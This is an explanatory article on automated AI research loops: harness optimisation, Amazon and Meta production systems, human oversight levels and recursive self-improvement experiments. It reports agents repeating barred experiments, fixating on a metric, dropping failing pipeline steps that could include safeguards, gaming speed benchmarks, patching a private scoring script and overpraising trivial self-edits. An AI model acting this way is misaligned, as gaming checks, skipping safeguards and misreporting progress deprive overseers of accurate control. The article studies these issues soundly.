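In a newer experiment, Nie and colleagues varied the starting artifact, batch size and credit horizon together. Claude Sonnet 5, the optimiser, rewrote the harness of an agent that ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent worked on TBLite, a set of tasks completed by typing commands into a terminal. The starting harness was either a single file or four modules. The optimiser received 1, 5 or all 35 of the training tasks at once, and 10%, 50% or 100% of the record from each.

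| Batch size | Credit horizon | Single file | Four modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.533 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.467 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.467 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.467 | 0.533 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 35 | 10% | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| 35 | 50% | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| 35 | 100% | 0.467 | 0.533 |

The scores are shares of test tasks solved. They range from 0.333 to 0.800, which looks like strong evidence that the settings matter. But each score rests on 15 tasks run once, so a single task is worth 0.067. For a harness that solves about half of the tasks, the standard error is

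√(0.5 × 0.5 / 15) ≈ 0.13

The same check works for the whole table. The 18 scores average 0.533, with a standard deviation of 0.11. If all 18 harnesses were equally good and every task equally hard, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.13 and a 44% chance that at least one harness scored 0.800 or more. Luck produces less variation when some tasks are easy or impossible for every harness, so the settings may still have had an effect, but the table alone isn't enough to establish one.

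Nie and colleagues conclude that the loop is most sensitive to the starting artifact. They began with the setting that scored 0.800 and changed one factor at a time. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.467 (seven tasks) for the starting artifact, 0.400 (six tasks) for the horizon and 0.333 (five tasks) for the batch size. The starting artifacts in this comparison included two published harnesses. The order of the three factors depends on differences of one task. The winner's curse also makes all three gaps look larger, because each includes the highest score in the table.

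The four-module harness scored 0.600 before the loop changed anything. Only one of its nine optimised versions did better, with 0.667, and four did worse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder set of similar tasks, the single-file harness that had scored 0.800 scored only 0.267. The best result there, 0.400, came from the four-module harness with a batch of 5 and full records. This sweep gives an engineer little reason to choose one setting over another.

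### A rule for dividing the context

Batch size and credit horizon compete for the same space, since showing more tasks leaves less room for the record of each. Nie and colleagues turned this into a rule and tested it with more tasks than the sweep had used. Let C be the number of tokens available for the learning context, B the number of tasks and L the number of steps shown from each. Then

C ≈ c_code + B × (c_task + c_step × L)

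Here c_code is the length of the artifact, c_task is the fixed text for each task, such as its instructions, and c_step is the average length of one step. About ten trial runs of the starting harness are enough to estimate them. Rearranging gives the number of tasks that fit:

B ≈ (C − c_code) / (c_task + c_step × L)

One more quantity is needed to choose L. The ratio c_task / c_step is the number of steps that take up as much room as the fixed text of one task. It was about 12 on TBLite. From their results there, Nie and colleagues set a target of eight steps, or about two-thirds of the ratio, and proposed using the same fraction elsewhere:

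L* ≈ (2/3) × (c_task / c_step)

The two-thirds factor comes from experiments and has no theoretical basis. With L = L*, each task uses c_task + (2/3) × c_task tokens, 60% for the fixed text and 40% for the steps. C does not appear in the formula for L*, so a larger context should hold more tasks rather than longer records.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that c_code is 5,000 tokens, c_task is 1,200, c_step is 100 and C is 25,000. The ratio c_task / c_step is 12, so L* = 8. Each task then takes 1,200 + 8 × 100 = 2,000 tokens, and B = (25,000 − 5,000) / 2,000 = 10. With 40 steps per task, only three tasks would fit.

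The researchers tested the rule on DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks. The ratio there was about 76, which gives a target of 51 steps. They tried three combinations of B and L at each of five context sizes and compared the one nearest the target with the best of the three. They also applied the fraction from DeepSWE to TBLite, where the target again came to about eight steps. The table shows how far each way of choosing a combination fell short of the best tested score, averaged over the five context sizes. The last row is calculated from their published scores.

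| Way of choosing | DeepSWE | TBLite |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds rule | 0.003 | 0.038 |
| Longest records | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| Most tasks | 0.031 | 0.082 |
| Random choice of the three | 0.021 | 0.060 |

On DeepSWE, the rule came within 0.008 of the best tested score at every context size. On TBLite, it matched or nearly matched the best score at four sizes but failed badly at 65,000 tokens, where it led to a harness that scored 0.441. At that size, 31-step records led to a harness that scored 0.626, the highest score in the whole experiment.

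The DeepSWE result is less impressive than it looks, because the rule always selected the middle of the three horizons, as anyone avoiding the extremes would have done. The experiment supports a moderate horizon but can't show that two-thirds is better than one-half or one. The scores are also somewhat noisy, since there were only 53 DeepSWE test tasks.

Enlarging the context improved scores surprisingly little. On DeepSWE, the best score was 0.237 with 60,000 tokens and 0.267 with 480,000. On TBLite, the best result came from the middle of the five context sizes. An engineer short of time or money could reasonably start with a small context.

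### Whether defaults could replace these choices

Nie and colleagues think the guesswork in setting up a loop is one reason few companies use them. They cite a 2025 survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated design, even to adjust a prompt. They hope researchers will eventually find defaults that work almost everywhere, like Adam, a training method that engineers commonly use for neural networks without much thought.

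The context rule is a modest step in that direction because it replaces a search over many settings with ten trial runs and a little arithmetic. The search can also pick a poor setting. The DeepSWE combination with the highest validation score, 0.324, scored only 0.199 on the test tasks, one of the lowest results. With 20 validation tasks, picking the top scorer was worse than following a rough rule. A default can save work if it does about as well as the tuning people would otherwise do.

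The optimiser can also look for the information itself. *AT-AT* (2026), which improves the tools that agents use, compared a coding agent that could search files of past runs with a single call to a language model that received shortened records. The coding agent did substantially better in both the airline and telecom tests. It also had more chances to think and act, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference. But when the optimiser can open any log and read as much as it needs, an engineer no longer has to set the horizon in advance.

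With defaults for B and L, people would still have to decide what the feedback contains. Yang and Shi couldn't have used a formula for context length to discover that their prompt was missing category names, and the engineer of the Breakout loop couldn't have used one to find the right winning score. The same sentence also had opposite effects on Banking77 and the translation task, which suggests that some instructions can't be good defaults because their value depends on what the starting prompt already contains. A loop could test the prompt with and without such a sentence and keep the better result, but only if someone had thought of the sentence and there were enough validation examples to tell the difference.

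## How long loops run and when people step in

Yang and Shi found the sentence their prompt needed by reading the logs, then ran the loop again with it. That was an intervention in their campaign. Interventions fall into four classes, according to what the person changes:

- A *repair* fixes something broken so that the loop can continue as planned.
- A *redirection* sends the search somewhere new under the same score and rules. An engineer on Meta's search-ranking loop did this by pointing the agent to the model's architecture.
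- A *change of objective* alters what counts as better, as when the mathematician decided how heavily to penalise missed edges.
- A *change of limits* alters what the loop may edit, spend or do without permission.

Language models now make many of the repairs and some of the redirections, but people still make nearly all of the changes to objectives and limits.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Engineers at Amazon used autoresearch for twelve weeks on two systems behind the company's book recommendations. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* describes their more than 220 experiments, including the failures and the changes people made as well as the final scores.

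System A turns each book into an *embedding*, a list of 128 numbers, so that related books end up close together. Its score, Recall@6, measures how often the six books nearest to one a customer bought include that customer's next purchase. System B gives each book a sequence of codes. Books with the same first code belong to the same broad group, and each further code they share puts them in a narrower one. Its score, weighted coherence, measures how similar the books within a group are, with half the weight on the broadest groups.

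| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent edits | The whole training script | Settings and model architecture |
| Time per experiment | 9 to 19 hours | 6 to 52 minutes |
| Relative cost per experiment | About 760 | 1 |
| Experiments | More than 60 in 6 runs | More than 150 in 15 runs |
| Who redirects the search | Another language model | A person, between runs |

Both systems averaged about ten experiments per run. At the usual speeds, a System B run would last between one and nine hours and a System A run between four and eight days. Running time is therefore a poor measure of how independently a loop works. A week of System A involves about as many decisions to keep or discard a change as one or two hours of Karpathy's original autoresearch.

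### Five recurring failures

The engineers sorted the problems they saw into five types.

| Failure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure faults | 18% of experiments | 37% of experiments in the worst run |
| Repeating known failures | About 5 incidents | At least 6 incidents |
| Getting stuck in one direction | At least 5 experiments | At least 5 experiments |
| Ignoring cost | No count | 10 experiments on one weak idea |
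| Fixating on the metric | Not applicable | No run out of 15 met all three criteria |

In the run with the worst infrastructure problems, 11 of the 30 experiments failed in a row before a person stepped in. The evaluator could not process a batch of codes ten times the usual size within its 600-second limit. At System B's speeds, the failures amount to between one and ten hours of lost work, but on System A the same streak could have lasted more than a week. A rule that stopped the loop and alerted someone after three identical failures would have prevented eight of the eleven.

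The engineers had barred the agent from changing the evaluation code, so it could not repair the evaluator. This restriction protects the score from tampering, but it also means that a person has to fix any fault in the evaluator.

Written instructions do not always stop an agent from repeating a failed experiment. The agent in System B had written instructions not to test training for 100 epochs (full passes through the data) again because it caused overfitting. The agent tried it at least six times, arguing each time that the circumstances were different, and every run overfitted. A strict ban is risky too, because a setting that fails with one kind of data may work with another.

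When System B got stuck, it spent five experiments on the same architecture and changed coherence by at most 0.008. In another run, it tried four values of a single setting and got results within 0.01 of each other. The ten experiments in the cost row were similar, with the agent trying an extra training objective that barely helped until the run was stopped. The categories overlap, so adding up the counts would give a false total.

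Metric fixation appeared only in System B, which had several competing goals. The agent raised coherence by dividing the books into more and smaller groups. At the deepest levels, many groups contained a single book, which made them useless for browsing. The engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the groups were.

None of the 15 runs met the targets for coherence, genre purity and group size together, so the table shows zero. That zero may have little to do with fixation, because the engineers concluded that these goals conflict whatever the settings. One of them designed a separate processing step outside the model. Their conclusion is plausible but not certain, because about 35% of System B's experiments were wasted on faults, repeats and marginal changes, and such a search could miss a solution that exists.

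### What the loops achieved alone

The agent's work and people's work are unusually easy to tell apart in System B's record, because people started every phase after the first by rewriting the instruction file.

| Phase | What changed | Best coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned version | Two to three days of human work | 0.348 |
| 1 | The agent searched for a better architecture | 0.691 |
| 2 | People moved to 10 million items and added genre purity | 0.692 |
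| 3 | People switched to embeddings based only on content | 0.633 |
| 4 | People combined content with customer behaviour | 0.735 |

In phase 1, the agent nearly doubled coherence without redirection. It found several design changes, including a deeper encoder, that stayed in place for the rest of the campaign. Phase 1 accounted for 0.343 of the total gain of 0.387, or 89%.

People deserve credit for more than the other 11%. In phase 2, they made the problem larger and added a second goal, so they may have made real progress even though the score stayed constant. Their redirection in phase 3 lowered the score, partly because content alone did not carry enough information and partly because the genre requirement blocked the trick of making groups smaller. The engineers say this failure led them to the combination in phase 4, which gave the best result. Phase 3 shows that people can redirect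 a loop badly, and a record that left it out would make their judgement look better than it was.

In System A, the agent achieved much less on its own.

| Set-up | Best Recall@6 | Compared with the hand-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned version | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| Agent editing settings and architecture | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| Agent editing the whole script | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| The same, with a model that fixes code | 5.48% | 1.45 |
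| The same, with a model that redirects | 6.90% | 1.82 |

The starting point may partly explain the difference. Engineers had spent four weeks hand-tuning System A, compared with two or three days for System B. An agent allowed to change only settings and architecture could not match the hand-tuned version of System A. After the engineers let it rewrite the whole script, it beat that version by 10% and then stalled.

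Automated repair brought the next gain. A model called the Code Fixer reads each script before it runs and corrects faults that would crash the experiment or waste computing time. On its first use, it corrected 14 faults in one script, including one that would have left an eight-processor job running on a single processor for more than ten hours. In an earlier design, one model described the faults and another fixed them, but this failed when the first model returned unreadable output 14 times in a row.

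Another model, the Criticizer, took over redirection. If the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments, it writes a few sentences suggesting a different area to search. The engineers found the 8% and five-experiment settings by trial and error. With a window of three experiments, the Criticizer reacted to noise, and with a window of eight, the loop had already wasted a lot of computing by the time it acted.

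The Criticizer gave its most useful advice when the agent was getting smaller and smaller gains from combining features that earlier processing had already compressed. It attributed the shrinking gains to the inputs rather than the model, and suggested directly representing which books people buy together. Recall@6 rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments, and later experiments built on the same idea. Cheng, Liu and colleagues had given this kind of hint by hand when their searches stalled.

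The evidence doesn't establish that the two helpers are as effective as the table suggests. The engineers added them one after the other during a single campaign, so each new set-up also started with everything the loop had already found. The helpers ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while the agent that wrote the scripts ran on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nobody tried Opus alone in the agent's role, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger model. The score of 6.90% is also the best from 11 evaluation dates; the average was 6.18%, which is still a large improvement at 1.63 times the hand-tuned result. Live tests were under way when the engineers wrote their account.

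System A also made one improvement that nobody had asked for. Its purchase data covered only about 17% of the books, and the hand-tuned version left out the rest. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed this gap and added a small network that creates an embedding from a book's text alone. In one experiment, coverage grew 5.8-fold, to nearly the whole catalogue.

People had not made coverage a goal, but the statistics about the data that they had put into the program revealed the gap. The engineers believe that the agent would otherwise have kept optimising for the 17% indefinitely. They also note a trade-off between coverage and recall. An acceptance rule based only on Recall@6 could have rejected the change, so judging its value required considering more than that score.

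### From hours to minutes at Meta

Experiments on large recommendation models need a lot of human attention even when the ideas are simple. A research cycle often takes three to seven days, and jobs fail because of wrong hardware settings, expired files or incompatible software. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system in which agents take an idea through coding, validation, training and analysis, and work on several ideas at once on different servers. The system can pause for a person at four points: choosing the idea, reviewing the code, submitting the training job and reviewing the results. In autonomous mode, it skips all four pauses.

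The Auto-RecSys team says that working on one idea by hand takes hours to days of a researcher's active attention. With Auto-RecSys, a researcher who checks only the idea and the code spends minutes on it, and autonomous mode takes even less. The team says researchers can now cover more than a dozen ideas with the attention one used to take.

These numbers are consistent, since a twelvefold saving on a four-hour job would leave 20 minutes, but they appear to be informal estimates. The paper gives no timings and does not state how many ideas or researchers the comparison covers. Like Amazon's estimate that autoresearch saved about eight engineer-weeks, the numbers are not based on a log of hours worked. They also leave out the work of building Auto-RecSys and introducing it to each new model. Each introduction starts with a session where a researcher points out the relevant files and helps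 fix errors.

The team counted how often the agent had to recover from operational failures over 31 experiments on one model. The agent records past errors and their fixes in a *playbook*, which it reads at the start of each session. As the playbook grew, recoveries fell from 4.0 per experiment to 1.3. The underlying model changed at the 21st experiment, and five experiments in a row needed recoveries. The last six averaged 0.5, with all three recoveries in a single experiment.

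This is good evidence that the playbook reduced failures, and that much of it needed relearning when the model changed. It is only indirect evidence about human time. The count covers the agent's own recovery steps and excludes bugs in the code written for each idea. A researcher may have helped with many of the early recoveries and few of the later ones, but the count does not separate recoveries that had help from those that did not.

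Auto-RecSys had more success with written warnings than Amazon did. Its playbook listed 19 things not to do, and most recorded errors did not return. This may be because the errors were of a different kind. A job with the wrong hardware setting fails every time and has a known fix, whereas an agent can always produce a reason to retry an unsuccessful training setting. Auto-RecSys also uses fixed scripts for operations that have to be exact, so it relies less on the model following instructions.

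In its longest reported stretch without human intervention, the agent made 970 log entries and 110 tool calls. It traced failed training jobs to a fault in a shared software library, rebuilt the affected packages and resubmitted the experiments. The paper does not give the stretch's duration in hours. A log entry can be a single observation, so the 970 entries are not comparable with Amazon's 220 experiments.

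### Which interventions loops can make themselves

Automation has gone furthest with repairs. System B handled some of them by automatically restoring the last working version, as it did after 4 of the 21 experiments in one run. This is enough when an experiment costs a few dollars. On System A, where an experiment cost hundreds of dollars, it made sense to pay for another model to check the script first. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* suggests choosing between these approaches by the cost of an experiment, though this general rule is based on only two systems.

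Agents have also repaired the loops they run in. In Auto-RecSys, the agents that monitored long training jobs kept stopping without warning after three to five hours, because each check added text to their context until it was full. An agent found the cause, designed a replacement that starts each check with a fresh prompt, and submitted the code change.

Some repairs come close to changing the agent's limits. After an Auto-RecSys experiment failed four times at the step that publishes the model, the agent switched to a procedure without that step. On servers with no graphics processor, it skipped the local validation run and submitted the training job directly. Li and colleagues count both as successes, and they may well be right, since the skipped steps could not have worked in those cases. But an agent that can drop a failing step can also drop a safeguard, so somebody should decide beforehand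 which steps are optional.

There are fewer recorded examples of redirection. Besides the Criticizer's advice, there is a case from Auto-RecSys in which six ideas that had worked on the old model failed on the new one. Without being asked, and without a separate critic, the agent concluded that the new model already captured the same information and moved on to ideas designed for that model. Neither project compared a person's redirection with a model's on the same stalled search, so it is unclear which would have been better.

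Neither project reports an agent changing its own objective, which Amazon's locked evaluator prevented, so the projects don't show how well an agent would do this. Amazon's engineers report that the agent never questioned whether its metric was the right one, and they consider this the most fundamental unsolved problem. The extension of coverage came closest to a change of objective, since it widened what the system did while the score stayed the same.

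People also set the main limits. At Meta, a researcher decides when a model's playbook is mature enough for autonomous mode. The Auto-RecSys team would like a future version to request review only when its confidence is low or the stakes are high. The agent's confidence would then partly determine how closely people supervise it, so that confidence would have to be accurate.

### How closely people supervise other agents

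Most companies that used agents in 2025 had people step in much sooner. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Their main results cover 86 systems in regular or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with an answer to this question, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. A step is one stage of an agent's work on a task, so ten steps may not complete one experiment in an improvement loop.

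The 9% that Nie and colleagues cite for automated design also comes from the survey. It is the share of systems that used tools to optimise prompts, about five of the 53 systems covered by that question. Another 45% had prompts that people drafted with help from a language model. Only one of the 20 interviewed teams had explored automated optimisation.

The teams' reasons are more informative than the percentages, which come largely from the researchers' professional networks and are now a year old. Teams limited their agents because they wanted reliable results and often had no quick way to check the work. An agent that handles insurance approvals may get feedback only when a patient's treatment is delayed. Coding agents can run tests, and an improvement loop has an evaluator, so both can do more before a person needs to check their work.

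AI developers have published newer data, mostly about coding agents. Anthropic measured the length of *turns* in Claude Code, its coding agent. A turn runs from a user's instruction until the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

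Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. New users let it act without approving each step about 20% of the time, and the most experienced did so over 40% of the time. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. With experience, people probably stop approving every action and instead watch for trouble, in which case fewer approvals do not mean less supervision.

Turn length differs from a well-known measure from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. In early 2026, METR's best result was nearly five hours. Anthropic explains in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, that this number describes task difficulty. The model succeeds half the time, in tests with no human interaction, on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The model itself may finish much sooner. Turn length also differs from total use.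 Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, which can consist of many short turns.

People have also begun to hand over larger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent. They found a nearly tenfold increase, over the first half of 2026, in the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at the same time.

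The heaviest 1% of Codex users averaged more than 60 hours of agent work per day, according to ifanr's *你的Codex 可能只解锁了1%，大神让它一天肝71小时* (2026). That takes at least three agents working in parallel, but none of them has to run for long without instructions.

Such totals limit how much attention each agent can get. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research teams used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. If the two kinds of workday are equally long, a researcher who only supervised could spend about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work. The actual time must be shorter, although OpenAI says complex tasks still need human oversight.

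The model can also be working for only a small part of a long run. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for his phone app. The run lasted 14.6 hours, but the model worked for only about 3.8 of them (26%). Another Claude session managed the agents, approving each one's plan and merging each finished feature after two AI reviewers had checked it. This is one developer's record of one night, and building features is not an improvement loop, but here a model gave approvals that Auto-RecSys leaves to a researcher in interactive mode.

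At Google DeepMind, people still steer most of the work even though AI writes most of the code. AI accounted for 91.3% of code changes by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But 11.9% of pull requests, the proposals to merge new code, counted as fully autonomous. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the work repeatedly or rewrote important parts.

A pull request can count as "fully autonomous" with up to two rounds of human instruction, so some of the 11.9% involved human help. The other 88.1% includes both pull requests that needed three brief corrections and ones that an engineer largely rewrote. That figure measures how often people were involved, but not how much total effort they put in.

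Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found that AI research as a whole had not accelerated significantly and that people remained involved as AI automated parts of the work. On November 29, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was referring to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next generation. His description is hard to reconcile with the October finding, unless the effect grew quickly in the weeks between them or he meant that AI sped up individual steps while the pace of the whole process still depended on the people steering it.

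## Letting the model do the set-up

If the pace of AI research depends on the people steering it, one remedy is to have a model do the set-up too. In a *nested loop*, an inner improvement loop works on a task, such as training a better model, while an outer loop edits the inner loop's instructions, harness or search procedure. The outer loop has to run the whole inner loop with each edit to score it.

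The outer loop saves people from tuning the inner one by hand, but it needs an evaluator, a budget and a stopping rule of its own. Another model could choose those in a third loop, but that loop would need all three as well. At some level, people have to supply them or the model has to make them up, and recent projects have tried both.

### A research agent that improves its own code

Weco AI, a company that sells research agents, built a nested loop called AIDE² to improve one of them. The agent's job is to edit code so that a given score rises. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe the system with a few equations. When an agent a works on a task, the inner loop is

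xᵢ = a(earlier programs, their public scores)

where xᵢ is the i-th program the agent writes. When the money for the task runs out, the agent hands in one program of its choice. Its grade is the average score of those programs on private data, over T tasks:

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ (private score of the program handed in for task t)

The outer loop has the same form, with agents in place of programs and grades in place of scores:

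aₖ = a_out(earlier agents, their grades)

Each rewrite starts from the agent with the highest grade so far. Agents see only public scores, so they can't tune their programs to the private data used to decide which agent survives. This separation mattered, because about a quarter of the rejected agents that received a grade had higher public scores than the best agent at the time.

| | Inner loop | Outer loop |
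|---|---|---|
| What it edits | The code for one task | The research agent's code |
| Evaluator | The task's public score | The average private score over all tasks |
| Budget | A fixed sum of money per task | 100 agents, including the first |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the money runs out | Stop after the hundredth agent |
| Choice of the best version | Up to the agent, and open to rewriting | Highest grade, fixed |

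Nesting also multiplies the cost. If each of K agents attempts T tasks R times, at b dollars per attempt, grading the agents costs up to K × T × R × b dollars. In a hypothetical case with 100 agents, 20 tasks, three attempts per task and $5 per attempt, that is up to $30,000.

The outer loop could rewrite the agent's prompts, its memory and its rules for choosing which program to edit next. People set the tasks, the scoring, the budgets and the language models (Claude Opus 4.7 for the outer loop and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash for the inner one). They also supplied a_out, the agent that proposed the rewrites, which Weco's engineers had developed over two years. a_out stayed the same throughout the main run, so the improved agents did none of the rewriting.

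The run lasted eight days without human intervention. Seven of the 99 rewrites each became the new best agent, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Of two further runs, one accepted two rewrites and the other accepted four.

Results on benchmarks not used for selection are better evidence because they avoid the winner's curse. The numbers after ± are standard errors, and higher scores are better throughout.

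| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming contests (performance rating) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench: Kaggle competitions (percentile) | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 72.2 ± 1.1 | 70.8 ± 0.7 |
| FML-Bench: machine-learning research code (improvement, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2: a weather model (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

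The gains carried over to new tasks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. The final agent's lead over the human-built one is less certain. The lead is large on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent did no better there than the pared-down starting agent, so it was a weak point of comparison. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the differences are about one standard error or less. The weather result comes from three runs of a single task.

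Many of the accepted changes fixed weaknesses that engineers would recognise. The starting agent put its entire history into every prompt. The final agent used a short summary instead, and by the end of a run its prompts were about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks. If at least 15% of its programs had crashed, its prompts also included up to three recurring error messages. The outer loop set the 15% threshold itself, whereas Amazon's engineers found the thresholds for their automated redirection by trial and error.

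The outer loop also replaced the search procedure. The starting agent always edited its highest-scoring program, so nearly every later program descended from one early draft. The final agent mostly chooses among five drafting strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", with a rule called UCB1. In its standard form, UCB1 picks the strategy j with the highest value of

(average score of j) + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

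where n is the number of attempts so far and nⱼ is the number that used strategy j. The second term favours strategies with few attempts. Suppose that after 40 attempts, one strategy has averaged 0.70 over 20 of them and another 0.60 over five. The first gets 0.70 + 0.61 = 1.31 and the second gets 0.60 + 1.21 = 1.81, so the agent tries the second.

One rule the loop added penalises programs whose scores look lucky, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the new benchmarks, it never changed which program the agent chose. They don't know which of the other added parts produce the gains.

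The final agent also gamed its metric less often, although the grade did not measure this. The researchers asked agents to speed up small programs for graphics processors, then used those programs to train a full model. They counted a case as gaming if a program ran more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that gain in training, or crashed. The rate fell from 55% of 38 cases to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The difference between the final agent and the human-built one is only three cases, and the measure also counts programs that work badly in training for reasons other than gaming. The rate may have fallen because the outer loop added a reminder to every code-writing prompt, saying that private data would decide the score.

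Another change affected the scoring. In one task, the private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single one failed, and the final agent's code contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch may have raised the agent's grade without making it a better researcher. If an agent's code can change how the private scoring runs, a later rewrite could also weaken that scoring.

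For self-improvement to speed up, an improved agent would have to be better at improving agents. To test whether this happens, the researchers put the best agent from the first half of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent over three runs each. The average grades ended at 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much to show a real advantage.

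*Meta-Harness*, another 2026 system, also searches over the code of an agent's harness. Srikanth and colleagues note that in earlier work of this kind, the harness is separate from the procedure that edits it. AIDE² produces an agent that could in principle take over the editing, but the agent did so only in the follow-up test. The main run was therefore closer to an ordinary harness search than the term "recursive self-improvement" suggests.

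Both approaches need an evaluator that stays useful as agents improve. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) says that self-improving agents often hit an "evaluation ceiling" and announces a method for getting past it. If an evaluator changes along with the agents, someone still has to check that it rewards the right thing.

### When the model decides what "better" means

A loop can also run without an external score. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted a draft or declared that it had finished.

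One version of the task set no goal, another asked the model to make itself happier, and the third asked for a better version of the model but let it decide what "better" meant. Each model ran each version three times, for 54 runs in total. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

The stopping point depended more on the model than on the task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped by themselves in all 18 of their runs, after about three versions on average. GPT-4o stopped by itself in one of nine runs. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and the model still hadn't stopped.

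The models also differed in what they changed. GPT-4o kept its prompt at 200 to 300 words but replaced about 30% of the distinct words each time. One of its edits kept the same structure and made word swaps such as "Innovative" for "Pioneering", and GPT-4o called the result a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 kept adding items such as "health literacy" to a list of values. Gemini 3 Pro gave itself a series of new personas, and GPT-5.1's prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400.

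Stroganov then checked whether the changes in the third version of the task had improved anything. For a sample of edits, each model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, judged the two answers without being told which was which. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when their order was reversed. Gemini was no longer available for this test.

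| Model | Runs in which it stopped by itself | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0 of 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 of 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Across all 76 comparisons, the new prompt won 18 times and the old one 16 times. Half of the new prompts' wins came from the Claude models' first edits, which won 9 of 12 comparisons against an empty prompt. Later edits, by any model, won only 9 of 60. The models judged the comparisons themselves, so the results show their preferences rather than measure quality, but even by that lenient standard most edits brought no improvement.

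Models that designed their own evaluation also did not account for chance. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and found none that mentioned that an apparent improvement might be luck. Meta's engineers, by contrast, trained variance probes to deal with this problem.

Stroganov still wrote the instructions, built the tools for drafting and testing, and normally limited each run to 20 versions, with at most 50 test conversations and 20 drafts per version. Eight of GPT-4o's nine runs ended because they reached a limit Stroganov had chosen, so in practice a human set the stopping rule for that model.

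### What replaced the AI Scientist's templates

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities, tries to produce machine-learning papers automatically, from the idea to the finished text. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two modes of the system, one that starts from a code template written by people and one that works without a template.

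Preparing a template takes substantial work. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, lists the template's parts as a file with the research goal, a program that trains a model on a dataset, a program that plots the results, and some example ideas. People can't reuse existing code as it is, because the system requires a special format. The testers had expected to need only a prompt, and they concluded that the template significantly limited the system's autonomy.

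When the AI Scientist is given a template, it plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. Without a template, it writes the first program itself and then tries many variations in four stages. It gets a basic version working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and removes components to see which ones matter. A language model picks the best program from each stage as the starting point for the next.

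The model also chooses the metrics, immediately after it has the idea. People no longer have to make this choice, but a model that already has a hypothesis may choose metrics that favour it. A program has to beat a baseline on those metrics to leave the second stage. People still designed the stages and decided when each one ends, with the last two ending when their budget runs out.

Removing the templates made the system more complicated and increased the computing it needs. Producing a paper takes anywhere from several hours to more than 15, and the system uses different language models for ideas, code, images and review. Some of the templates' content moved into the general prompts, which include detailed rules for writing and saving experiments and a list of ten example datasets. This still saves human effort because people write those prompts once for many topics.

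Yamada and colleagues tested the template-free mode by submitting three of its papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They gave the system the workshop's theme and filtered its output by hand at every stage, keeping ideas that fitted the theme and code that did what the idea required. One paper's average score was 6.33, high enough for acceptance at the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

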